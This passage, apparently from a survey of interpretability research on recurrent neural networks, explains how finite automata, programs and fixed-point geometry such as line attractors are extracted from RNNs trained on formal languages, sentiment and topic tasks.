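The parity language contains every string of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. A finite automaton can recognise it. Such a machine has a fixed set of states, including a starting state and some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input symbol. Parity needs two states, "even" and "odd", so its table has four entries. The machine starts in "even", switches state at every 1, stays in the same state at every 0, and accepts a string, whatever its length, if it finishes in "odd".

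*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) sets out the standard test for how many states a language needs. Two beginnings of a string are equivalent if every possible continuation leads to both being accepted or both being rejected. In the parity language, "1" and "1011" are equivalent because both contain an odd number of 1s, but "1" and "11" are not, because "11" contains an even number. A finite automaton can recognise a language exactly when there are finitely many of these equivalence classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class. Parity therefore needs two states, one for odd and one for even. No finite automaton recognises the language of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, because it has infinitely many classes: a machine would have to store exactly how many a's it had read.

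The same test defines a state in an RNN. Two hidden vectors represent the same state if no future input could make the network's outputs differ, even if the vectors contain different numbers.

### Extracting an automaton step by step

A parity network with two ReLU units, u and v, and hand-picked weights is small enough to show the whole procedure:

uₜ = ReLU(uₜ₋₁ − 2vₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

vₜ = ReLU(uₜ₋₁ − 2vₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 1)

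Both units start at 0, and the output is u − 2v, which equals 1 if the network has read an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise.

First, the analyst runs the network on many strings and records the hidden state after every symbol. In this network, only the states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) occur. Second, the analyst groups the states. Here each state forms its own group, but the states of a trained network are usually scattered, so a clustering algorithm has to group those that lie close together. Third, the analyst records which group comes next for each group and input symbol.

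| State (u, v) | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (2, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The last step merges equivalent states. The first and third rows have the same output and the same successors, so any continuation gives the same output from (0, 0) as from (2, 1). Merging them leaves the two-state automaton for parity.

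The automaton describes the mechanism. It predicts the output for strings of any length, and that changing the state from (0, 0) to (2, 1) would not affect later outputs. It does not explain the weights, though they are easy to explain in this case: v becomes 1 only when a 1 arrives in the odd state, and the weight of −2 then cancels the 2 that has built up in u. In a trained network with 100 units, an analyst can have a perfect automaton without knowing how the weights implement it.

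### Results on the Tomita languages

Giles and colleagues extracted automata from trained networks in 1992, and Omlin and Giles published further work in 1996. According to Marzouk and de la Higuera's *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), most early methods assumed that the hidden states of a well-trained network gather in clusters that correspond to the states of the smallest automaton. The methods differed mainly in how they found the clusters. Some cut the state space into equal boxes. Even halving each unit's range gives about a million boxes for 20 units, although a trained network may visit very few of them.

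The usual benchmark is Tomita's 1982 set of seven languages over the letters a and b. The table follows the version in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022). The state counts leave out the "dead" state that a machine enters when no continuation could make the string acceptable.

| Language | Strings that belong | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only a's | 1 |
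| 2 | Repetitions of ab | 2 |
| 3 | An odd run of a's is always followed by an even run of b's | 4 |
| 4 | No three a's in a row | 3 |
| 5 | Even number of a's and even number of b's | 4 |
| 6 | Numbers of a's and b's differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | A run of b's, then a's, then b's, then a's (any run may be empty) | 4 |

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) extracted correct automata for all seven by querying the network. They adapted L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string belongs to the language, which they could answer by running the network on it. For parity, the algorithm would find that the empty string and "1" are classified differently, so the automaton needs at least two states. It would also find that "0" and "11" behave like the empty string under every continuation tried so far. It then proposes an automaton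 and makes an equivalence query, which checks whether the proposal is right and, if not, returns a string on which it fails. Running the network can't answer this second kind of query directly, so Weiss and colleagues had to approximate the answer.

Merrill and Tsilivis avoided equivalence queries. They trained plain tanh networks with 100 units on 100,000 strings per language, and all the networks reached perfect accuracy, even on strings longer than those in training. Their method builds a tree with a state for each prefix of each string in a small sample. The string "abab", for example, gives five states: the empty string, a, ab, aba and abab. The method merges two states if the network classifies them the same way and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction. In a network that has learned language 2, the empty string, ab and abab should merge, as should a and aba, which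 leaves a loop between two states. A standard algorithm then removes the remaining redundant states.

With 300 sample strings, this method produced the correct automaton for languages 1 to 6 every time. For language 7, the automaton was correct in three of five runs and agreed with the network on an average of 99.6 per cent of test strings. A method based on ordinary clustering also succeeded on the first six languages but scored only 57 per cent on the seventh, where it put everything in one state.

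Merrill and Tsilivis also compared networks at different points in training. A network for language 6 classified every test string correctly after both two and 20 passes through the data, but after 20 the method could extract the right automaton from far fewer strings. Across the first six languages, the extracted automata tended to have fewer states before the final clean-up as training continued. The networks' answers would not have revealed this change, because they were already perfect.

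The accuracy figures make these results look more conclusive than they are. When a network has learned a language perfectly, any method that works out the language from labelled strings will agree with the network, even if it captures nothing about the network's states. A stricter test would be to extract an automaton from a network that makes mistakes and check whether the automaton makes the same ones.

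### Kolen's two objections

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that extraction could produce automata that did not describe the network at all. Extraction treats nearby hidden states as one state, which is safe only if they go on to behave alike. The first objection is that in some networks small differences grow, so nearby states can later behave differently.

The one-unit network hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) shows the problem in a mild form. If an analyst groups its states by sign, an input of −1 takes the state 0.757 to 0.474, which is positive, but takes 0.474 to −0.053, which is negative. The "positive" group therefore has two successors for the same input, and the extracted machine's next state appears random. The analyst can remove this particular ambiguity by splitting the positive states at 0.5.

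In other systems, no amount of splitting helps. One of Kolen's examples takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part. It outputs A below 1/3, B from 1/3 to 2/3, and C above 2/3. Starting values of 0.100 and 0.101 both give A, A, B, C, B, A, B, C as the first eight outputs. At the ninth, the values are 0.600 and 0.856, and the outputs are B and C. Smaller groups would only delay this divergence. If an analyst divides the interval into any number of groups of equal width, doubling stretches each group over exactly two groups, so each still has two possible successors.

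Kolen showed the same behaviour in a network of three tanh units that receives no input and whose output depends on the sign of the first unit. A thousand starting states inside a ball of radius 0.01 still gave the same output after ten steps. After 17 steps they gave different outputs, and after 50 they had spread over the whole region the network visits.

The second objection is that the kind of machine an observer finds may depend on how the observer measures. Kolen imagines a point moving round a circle at constant speed while an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). If the point moves 60 degrees between observations, the observer records rrrlll over and over. If the observer instead divides the circle into three equal parts, labelled r, c and l, the same motion gives rrccll over and over.

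Kolen then pools the sequences from points moving at many different speeds. With two regions, the result is a language in which each run of r's is followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length. Recognising it takes a machine with a stack, a memory that grows with the input. With three regions, the same points produce a language in which three runs have to match, and a stack is not enough to recognise it. This language is two levels of complexity above those a finite automaton can recognise.

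This objection has less force against a network that has learned to accept or reject strings, because the task, not the observer, fixes what the output means. The observer still chooses how to group the hidden states. When Merrill and Tsilivis loosened their similarity threshold for language 2, their method merged too many states and produced an automaton that accepted only the empty string. With a strict threshold, it produced many redundant states, which the clean-up step reduced to the correct two. It is therefore safer to make too many groups than too few, because an exact procedure can merge equivalent states afterwards, but nothing in the automaton shows that a group should have been split.

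Kolen accepted that none of this matters to an engineer who wants only the automaton. Others had already tried to prevent the first problem by changing the networks. Zeng and colleagues replaced the continuous state with a step function, and Das and Mozer made the network cluster its states during training. Kolen replied to Zeng and colleagues that efficient algorithms could already learn such languages without a network.

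### Training with noise

Oliva and Lago-Fernández replied more directly much later, in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020). They trained tanh networks of 20 units while adding random noise to each unit's total input, before the tanh. Such noise barely changes a unit's value when its input falls on the flat ends of the tanh curve.

Training also penalised large weights, which pushed unneeded units towards zero, where noise affects them most. To keep the penalty and the noise from conflicting, Oliva and Lago-Fernández multiplied each unit's noise by its previous value. A unit at zero then receives no noise and can stay there, while an active one has to settle near 1 or −1.

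The networks learned nine languages, including parity and versions of the Tomita set, as well as addition in bases 2 and 4, all with perfect accuracy. In the network for Tomita language 3, only four of the 20 units were active, and each took values close to 1 or −1. The hidden states formed eight tight clusters. From each cluster, a given input symbol always led to the same cluster, so the analysts could write out the transition table without drawing boundaries between states. Merging equivalent states reduced the eight to five, which is the size of the smallest automaton for the language, counting the dead state.

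The weights also became much easier to inspect. In colour plots of the weight matrices, only weights involving the active units differed noticeably from zero. For language 3, that leaves 16 of the 400 recurrent weights to explain, all of them connections among four units. In the network for base-4 addition, six units were active, but only unit 14 sent anything back into the recurrent layer. To add two numbers digit by digit, a network needs to remember only whether to carry a 1 to the next step, so Oliva and Lago-Fernández inferred that unit 14 stored the carry. This is a partial reading of the weights, because the pattern of connections shows which unit can hold memory, but they did not derive the transition table from the weight values.

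Two further tests address Kolen's first objection. The first used strings of a million symbols, though no training string had been longer than 100. The noisy networks kept perfect accuracy, whereas an LSTM trained on language 3 began to fail after about 300,000 symbols. In the second test, the researchers pushed the hidden state away from its cluster by random amounts, and it returned to the centre of the correct cluster within a few steps. Small differences shrink in these networks, but they grow in Kolen's examples.

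The tests show that a network can implement an automaton stably, but the training method was designed to produce that stability. In a network trained without noise, a typical unit took values across the whole range from −1 to 1. Kolen's warning therefore still applies to an ordinary network until someone has tested whether its states are stable.

### What no procedure can decide

Tests on long strings leave infinitely many strings untested, so it would be better to prove that a network and an automaton always agree. A fast procedure can check this for two deterministic finite automata. For RNNs, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) proved in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* that two problems are undecidable for language models with one layer of ReLU units and rational weights of unlimited precision. No algorithm can always determine whether two of these networks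 assign the same probability to every string, or whether a network with fewer units could replace a given one.

The proof relies on the fact that such a network can run any computer program. Siegelmann and Sontag had shown this in 1995 for networks with a slightly different activation function, which pairs of ReLU units can imitate. The main trick is to store a stack of bits in one number, as the digits of a fraction in base 4. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes

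1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64 = 0.265625

The network puts another 1 on top by adding 1 and dividing by 4, which gives 0.31640625. It removes the top bit by multiplying by 4 and subtracting that bit. ReLU units can read the top bit exactly, because the number is at least 1/4 if the bit is 1 and less than 1/12 if it is 0. Two such stacks, plus a way to mark when each is empty, provide all the memory a computer needs. They can represent the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with one stack for each side of the current position. Siegelmann and Sontag needed 886 units for a network that could simulate any Turing machine.

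For any program, one can build a network that executes one step of the program for each symbol it reads. The alphabet has one letter, a. While the program is running, the network predicts another a or the end of the string with a probability of one half each. At the step where the program halts, the probability of the end rises to about 0.73. This network is equivalent to one that always predicts one half for each exactly when the program never halts. A procedure that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

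The result on smaller networks follows in the same way. The trivial network needs no hidden units, so the network that runs the program can be reduced to zero hidden units exactly when the program never halts.

Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that equivalence between such a network and a probabilistic finite automaton is also undecidable. The construction above suggests why, since an automaton with a single state can also predict one half every time. But they found that if a network's probabilities for all finite strings add up to 1, an algorithm can at least approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that the network and the automaton give to the same string.

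These theorems come closer than anything else to proving Ferrone and Zanzotto's verdict that the learned function is impossible to analyse, but they rule out only a method that works for every network. An analyst may still be able to prove what a particular network does, as with the two-unit parity network, whose three states and six transitions cover every possible string. The same limit applies to computer programs, which programmers read and understand every day even though no procedure can decide in general whether two programs do the same thing.

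### Finite precision

The usual reply to the undecidability results is that real computers do not store numbers with unlimited precision. Each entry in the stack above uses one base-4 digit, or two bits, so a 32-bit number can hold at most 16 entries, and deeper stacks lose their contents. A network whose units have finitely many possible values has finitely many hidden states, so it is a finite automaton. In principle, an algorithm could compare it with another automaton by checking every state.

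A network of only 16 units with 32 bits each has 2⁵¹² possible hidden states, a number with 155 digits. That is too many for a computer to list or a person to interpret. Knowing that every real RNN is a finite automaton therefore helps an analyst only when the network visits few states, or when its many states fall into a few groups that behave alike, as in the noisy networks above.

Some of the comparisons remain hard even with limited precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera showed that approximating the largest difference in probability is NP-hard even for strings of limited length, so no fast algorithm for it is known. They note that their argument extends to LSTMs and to networks with finite precision.

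Precision also affects which kind of machine an analyst should look for. Merrill and Tsilivis cite Weiss and colleagues, who found that LSTMs can learn to count, whereas plain tanh networks and GRUs cannot. A counter that goes up to a million needs a million states in a finite automaton but only one variable in a program. For an LSTM, a finite automaton might therefore be a clumsy approximation of a simpler machine that uses a counter.

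### From networks to Python code

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted programs with variables instead of lists of states. Their automatic method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest RNN that can solve a task with perfect accuracy. The update and the output rule in these RNNs are small feedforward networks with ReLU units. These networks can have no hidden layers, in which case the update is linear apart from a constant.

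They report that even these minimal networks usually have weights that look random, and they explain this by symmetries, such as the freedom to change the basis of a linear update. Consider a network that only has to remember the last two numbers it read, p (the latest) and q (the one before). The obvious design stores p in one unit and q in another, and its recurrent matrix contains a single 1 and three 0s. But the network could equally well store p + 2q and 3p + 7q. Its update would then be

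h₁ ← 14h₁ − 4h₂ + x

h₂ ← 49h₁ − 14h₂ + 3x

where x is the new number. Nothing about 14, −4, 49 and −14 suggests a network that just moves p into the place of q. Yet substituting the two stored sums gives x + 2p and 3x + 7p, as it should.

MIPS looks for a basis in which such a matrix is as simple as possible. For linear updates it uses the Jordan normal form, a standard form in which the coordinates interact as little as possible. In the example, this recovers a matrix with a single 1. The method then simplifies the input weights and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Liao, 2024) compares the code extracted with and without these steps from a network that adds up the last five numbers. The change of basis simplified the recurrent part of the program, and rounding turned all the program's variables into whole numbers.

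Next, MIPS examines the hidden states. If they form clusters and the number of clusters is a power of two, it tries to interpret them as combinations of bits. If they lie on a regular grid, it tries to match them to whole numbers. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method then searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the transitions and writes it as Python code. For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. The resulting program was the ripple adder, the method of carrying digits that children learn at school. This result agrees with what Oliva and Lago-Fernández inferred from the connections of unit 14, using different networks and methods.

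Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks involving lists of bits or whole numbers, and counted a task as solved only if the Python program was always right. MIPS solved 32 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest language model, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS did not, and neither solved the other 19.

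The 30 failures matter more here than the comparison with GPT-4. Michaud and colleagues excluded every task that their RNNs could not learn perfectly, so in each of these 30 cases a small network had solved the problem, but the method could not turn its solution into a correct program. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), describes MIPS as a small step towards the long-term aim of converting AI models into programs that can be proved correct.

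### How a parity network comes to form an automaton

Training rewards only correct answers on the training strings, so a network could succeed by memorising them, without learning an automaton. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) studies why a network sometimes does more than memorise. After training on the parity of every string of up to ten symbols, its RNN with 100 ReLU units gave correct answers for strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

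They extracted an automaton after each pass through the training data by giving every string its own state and then merging states whose hidden vectors were nearly the same. At first the automaton had only a few states, with random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate branch for every training string, which amounts to memorising the answers. States began to merge at about the time the training error reached zero. Once enough had merged for every transition to lead back to an existing state, the automaton was finite and the error fell suddenly for strings of all lengths.

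Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two strings have similar hidden states and need the same answer, but only one of them gets it. Moving the other state closer to the first also brings its output closer to the correct answer, so training tends to pull the two together. In a simplified model of this interaction, two states merge only if they need the same outputs after every continuation in the training data, and if

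C < N × Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

Here m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. N is the number of continuations, G is the factor by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each step, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the design. Since G is below 1, merging is easier for long strings, whose states have had more steps to draw together. Merging also requires enough training data and small enough initial weights.

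The experiments matched these predictions fairly well. All 103,460 pairs of merged states agreed on every future output. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights, they found a sharp boundary between networks that classified strings of length 100 perfectly and networks that did no better than guessing, although they had all learned the training strings. Experiments with tanh units and with randomly generated automata gave similar results.

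Many equivalent states never merged, so the final automaton had far more than two states, though the standard algorithm for combining equivalent states reduced it to two. The model predicts that the states of short strings may stay separate, but some equivalent states of longer strings also stayed separate. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that these never came close to each other during training, in which case the model would not apply to them.

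The study also bears on Ferrone and Zanzotto's point that training does not reward a network for keeping its input recoverable. During the tree phase, each training string has its own hidden state, so a lookup table could recover the string, but the network has learned no general rule. In this task, merging the states destroys that information and leaves an automaton that a person can understand.

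### Why natural language is harder

Parity has two input symbols, so an analyst can observe every transition thousands of times. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains why extraction works less well for ordinary text. Algorithms such as L* take too long with a large vocabulary, and clustering methods are faster but less precise. One news dataset contains 205,927 words of text and 20,317 different words. About half of those different words appear no more than about twice. An automaton with 40 states would need 812,680 table entries for that vocabulary, roughly four times the number of words in the text.

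Wei and colleagues fill in missing transitions by copying them from similar states and by assuming that an unfamiliar word often leaves the state unchanged. The automaton then matches the network's outputs more closely, but the added transitions are guesses about what the network would do. Grouping states also discards differences within each group, and in an LSTM those differences may carry context from much earlier in the text.

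## A sentiment classifier that adds up evidence along a line

An automaton suits a task whose states can be listed, such as "even" and "odd". A review can be favourable to any degree, so a network that judges reviews may need a state that varies continuously. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) treated the hidden state as a point in space and studied how it moves as the network reads.

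They trained four kinds of RNN to label texts as positive or negative: plain RNNs, LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate RNNs, a simpler design with one gate per unit. The texts were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and 11,855 sentences about films from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The table gives the percentage of test examples that the best network of each kind labelled correctly. It also includes a "bag of words" model, which adds up a fixed score for each word and ignores word order.

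| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Plain RNN | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update-gate RNN | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

The bag of words came within 2.5 percentage points of the best RNN on every dataset and beat all four RNNs on IMDB. Most of the task therefore requires only adding up word scores, though a network could still do this in a complicated way.

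### Fixed points and linear approximations

The method for finding out comes from *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012). It works because even a complicated update rule behaves simply near a fixed point.

The analyst first looks for fixed points with the input set to zero. Let F(h) be the state that follows h when there is no input, and let N be the number of units. The quantity

q(h) = |h − F(h)|² / N

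is the average squared change in a unit over one step, and it equals zero exactly at a fixed point. Starting from a state that the network visited while reading real text, the analyst adjusts the state, but not the weights, to make q as small as possible. Repeating this from many starting states gives a map of the places where the network's state hardly moves. Sussillo and Barak point out that q need not reach zero. A state that drifts noticeably only over thousands of steps is as good as fixed for a text of a few hundred words.

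The next step is to replace the update near each fixed point h* with its best linear approximation:

hₜ − h* ≈ J(hₜ₋₁ − h*) + Kxₜ

Each entry of the matrix J gives the change in one unit's next value per small change in another unit's current value. K does the same for the inputs. Both matrices come from differentiating the network's update rule, using the trained weights. In the one-unit network hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), J is the sensitivity 2(1 − h²). At the stable fixed point near 0.96, J is about 0.17, so a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. At the other fixed point, 0, J is 2 and a small disturbance doubles.

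With many units, the analyst computes the eigenvectors of J, the directions in which a disturbance changes size without changing direction. Each step multiplies a disturbance along an eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. The disturbance fades if the eigenvalue is below 1 in magnitude, grows if it is above 1, and persists if it is very close to 1.

Sussillo and Barak tried this on a 1,000-unit network that stored three bits, each set to 1 or −1 by the latest pulse on its own input. Searching from 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Most of the others were saddles, which attract the state in every direction but one. As they gradually strengthened a pulse, the state moved closer to a saddle and then crossed over to another memory. This explained how the network switched a bit, but it did not assign a role to any of the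 roughly one million recurrent weights. They warned that they had deliberately chosen simple tasks and that the method might not work on harder ones.

### Two units, one lasting direction

A linear network with two units, u and v, shows how a state can keep some of what it receives and forget the rest:

u ← 0.75u + 0.25v + input to u

v ← 0.25u + 0.75v + input to v

If both units rise by the same amount, the change lasts forever, because that direction has an eigenvalue of 1. If one rises and the other falls by the same amount, the change halves at every step, because that direction has an eigenvalue of 0.5. The network therefore preserves the average of the two units while the difference between them decays. The table shows the network processing four words, starting with both units at zero.

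| Word | Input to (u, v) | State after the word | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| table | (0.4, −0.4) | (1.15, −0.15) | 0.5 |
| awful | (0, −1) | (0.83, −0.83) | 0 |
| great | (1, 0) | (1.41, −0.41) | 0.5 |

Each "great" adds 0.5 to the average, and each "awful" subtracts 0.5. "Table" changes both units but not their average, so its effect soon disappears. An output based on the average would correctly indicate more praise than criticism.

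Neither unit stores this score by itself. After "awful", u is 0.83 even though the evidence is balanced. The four recurrent weights don't have separate functions either, since all four are needed to preserve the average and shrink the difference. The network is easy to describe only in a different basis, with the average and the difference as coordinates.

### The line in the trained networks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same arrangement in networks with many more units. In the LSTM they describe in most detail, which was trained on Yelp, two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in hidden states, whereas the states of an untrained LSTM were spread over many more. When they started the trained network from a state it had visited and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

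For each design, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a nearly straight curve. Points arranged this way form a line attractor, which draws the state back if something pushes it off the line but lets it stay anywhere along it. The output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the line, so the state's position along it determined the network's classification. The line's direction combines many units, unlike Radford and colleagues' single sentiment unit. The LSTM's units looked inscrutable when plotted one by one.

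The eigenvalues show how long a word's effect on the network's state can last. Along the line, where decay was slowest, a disturbance took about 1,000 words to shrink to 37 per cent of its size. In the next two slowest directions it took about 100 words, and in the rest it faded faster. After 175 words, about the length of an average Yelp review, 84 per cent of a disturbance would remain in the slowest direction and 17 per cent in each of the next two.

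To measure each word's effect, the researchers multiplied its input vector by K. Positive words such as "amazing" and negative words such as "horrible" moved the state in opposite directions along the line, while neutral words barely moved it. The researchers had classed words as positive, negative or neutral by their scores in a bag-of-words model, so this result also shows that the network and the simpler model weighted words similarly.

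They concluded that in nearly all cases the network mainly counted positive and negative words. One plain RNN trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation instead, but the other combinations of design and dataset gave similar results. For this task, the composition function that Ferrone and Zanzotto thought impossible to interpret is close to a running total.

The linear approximation was much more accurate over one step than over a whole review. Using the approximation at the nearest fixed point, Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of around 10 per cent. They measured this error relative to the length of the whole state vector, which is a lenient test if the state moves only a little at each word. Over many steps the errors accumulated, and the predicted path diverged from the real one. The linearised network was a much worse classifier than the LSTM,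 so it cannot replace the trained network. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so a linear system can do most of the task.

### How "not" changes the words that follow

A running total also cannot explain why the gated networks beat the bag of words on Yelp. Adding up fixed scores gives "not bad" the score of "not" plus the score of "bad", whatever their order. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied this problem in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, using a GRU trained on Yelp. Shuffling the words of the test reviews lowered the network's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, so it used word order.

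They first trained networks on an artificial language in which "extremely" doubled the value of the next word and "not" reversed the values of the next four. The networks again stored the running total along a line. But "extremely" and "not" pushed the state off the line, to places where the following words had different effects. The state stayed off the line for one word after "extremely" and for four after "not".

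Adding a third quantity, m, to the two-unit example shows how this can work. Normally m is 0. The word "not" sets it to 1, and it then shrinks by a fifth after each following word. Each word changes the running total by its usual score multiplied by (1 − 2m). Directly after "not", m is 1 and "good" counts as −1 instead of 1. With one neutral word in between, m is 0.8 and "good" counts as −0.6. As the tenth word after "not", "good" counts as 0.73, so the negation has little effect by then. The formula multiplies part of the state by the new input, which the linear approximation cannot do because its K is fixed.

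To find the modifying words in the network trained on real reviews, the researchers measured how much K changed after the network read each of the 10,000 most common words. Large changes followed "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as less obvious words such as "zero" and "worst". These words moved the state mainly within a plane at right angles to the line. Negating words moved it to one part of the plane and intensifying words to another. A displacement in this plane halved after about two words in one direction and about three in the other. Adding three terms like the product in the example to K reproduced 98 per cent of its variation across the modifying words.

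The strongest evidence came from an experiment in which Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed, at every step, the part of the state that lay in the few directions used by modifying words. The network still added up positive and negative words but no longer responded properly to "not" and "extremely". Its accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing the same number of random directions made almost no difference.

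The analysis also found two effects that nobody had been looking for, both of which contributed very little to accuracy. The network's initial state lay far from the line, in a position that strengthened the first words of a review much as "extremely" would. Moving it out of the modifier plane lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews. The last words of a review also counted for more, because a word's effect was large at first and took about 50 steps to settle to its lasting value.

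As a further check, they added the mechanism to the bag-of-words model. The new model let 400 modifying words change the scores of later words, with an effect that faded over time, and it treated the beginning and end of a review separately. This raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, closing about 90 per cent of the gap to the GRU's 95.84. The description therefore contains nearly everything needed for the GRU's performance, though this doesn't prove that the GRU works in the same way. With the vocabulary of 90,000 words, the new model has around 540,000 weights. Nearly all of them are scores for particular words in particular circumstances, while the GRU's own weights still have no such labels.

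### Why individual weights remain unlabelled

This is partly because training changes the weights surprisingly little. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (2020), Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues trained an LSTM with two layers of 256 units to classify film reviews. They split each trained weight matrix into its random starting values and the changes made in training. The starting values made up most of the final matrix, so the size of a single weight mostly reflects its starting value.

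The changes were simple enough to approximate with a matrix of rank 10, which is a sum of ten patterns that each map one combination of units to another. Adding only these ten patterns to the random values preserved the network's accuracy. For a 256 by 256 matrix, ten such patterns take 5,120 numbers to specify instead of 65,536.

An explanation of the weights has to include both the random starting values and the changes made by training. When Schuessler and colleagues applied the same approximation to the whole matrix, including the random part, they needed more than half of its 256 possible patterns to come close to full accuracy. They also trained plain RNNs on three simpler tasks and then shuffled the random starting values while keeping the learned changes. Performance dropped sharply, except where the starting values were very small. Training had adapted the changes to the particular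 random numbers already there.

### From a line to a triangle

A single running total may not be enough to sort text into more than two categories. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained gated networks to sort news articles and encyclopedia entries by topic. With three topics, the fixed points formed a rough triangle. A word such as "football" moved the network's state towards the sports corner, but most words hardly moved it.

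Three topics require only two dimensions because the network has to choose the topic with the most evidence. Scores of 5, 3 and 2 lead to the same choice as 8, 6 and 5, so the network can discard the overall level and keep two differences. With N topics, it needs N − 1 dimensions. Four topics gave a tetrahedron, which is three-dimensional, and networks trained on an artificial language followed the rule for up to ten categories.

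The rule fails when the categories are related. Ratings from one to five stars could need four dimensions, but the networks used two, roughly for how favourable a word was and how intense. "Horrible" therefore had a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars. When a text could have two emotion labels at once, the network also needed two dimensions, because it decided on each label independently. Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes from a table of how often each word occurred in each category, so much of the geometry comes from the data. However, a strong penalty on large weights during training could reduce the number of dimensions.

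The 2026 study *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* tested these ideas on short requests to a voice assistant, such as asking for the weather or a song. With seven kinds of request, the rule predicts six dimensions, but in one comparison GRUs and plain RNNs with 20 units used four and LSTMs used five. The fixed points did not form a continuous surface either. A GRU with 16 units had only three stable fixed points and four saddles, yet the final states of its sentences formed seven clear clusters, one for each kind of request. Fixed points alone are therefore not enough to identify the categories here. The requests are so short that the network may not need a stable state for each category.

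The study also used the geometry to explain the network's mistakes. In a set of questions about air travel, nearly three quarters of the examples were about flights. The network answered 93.7 per cent of the test questions correctly but got every question about meals wrong, having seen only six in training. States for many rare categories ended up mixed together in one region. The network failed on questions about flight numbers for a different reason. Their final states formed a fairly distinct group, but the output weights for that category pointed in the wrong direction, so the network often gave the wrong answer even though a probe would have found the information in the state.

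### Following the mechanism down to the connections

The networks that judged sentiment or sorted articles by topic stay roughly where they are on the line or triangle when there is no input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the input keeps the network's state moving. They trained plain RNNs with ReLU units, given only random noise as input, to produce sequences with the same statistics as those from a hidden Markov model. Such a model is a random process that jumps between a few unseen states and produces symbols with probabilities that depend on its current state.

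Without noise, the trained networks always settled at a single fixed point, rather than having a stable fixed point for each state of the Markov model. With noise, a network imitating a two-state model circled between two regions where it moved slowly, one for each state. Torre and colleagues report that linearising around the fixed point gave little insight, since the network's normal activity took place elsewhere. They instead mapped the slow and fast regions by running the network many times from different starting points.

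They then examined the weights of a network with 150 units to find the cause of the jumps. Two sets of three units, which they call kick neurons, were inactive in the slow regions and switched on as a jump began, one set for each direction. Units within a set had positive weights to each other and negative weights to the other set. Two larger groups, comprising about 70 units, also reinforced themselves and inhibited each other. Each group had positive weights to one set of kick neurons and negative weights to the other.

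These connections suggest that a jump starts when noise builds up in one of the larger groups and pushes the matching kick neurons above zero, where a ReLU unit begins to pass on a signal. The kick neurons then seem to reinforce each other and drive the state quickly to the other slow region. To test this, Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons or cut off the noise that reached them through the larger group. Either change left the network stuck in its current region. Doubling the kick neurons' activity or the noise drive made the state overshoot the other region. Cutting off or doubling the noise to units outside the larger groups left the jumps intact.

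This analysis explains what whole blocks of weights contribute, which the sentiment studies could not do. But it still describes only groups and the signs of their connections, and it does not derive the rate of jumping from the values of the network's 22,500 recurrent weights.

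## Networks that memorise and repeat a sequence

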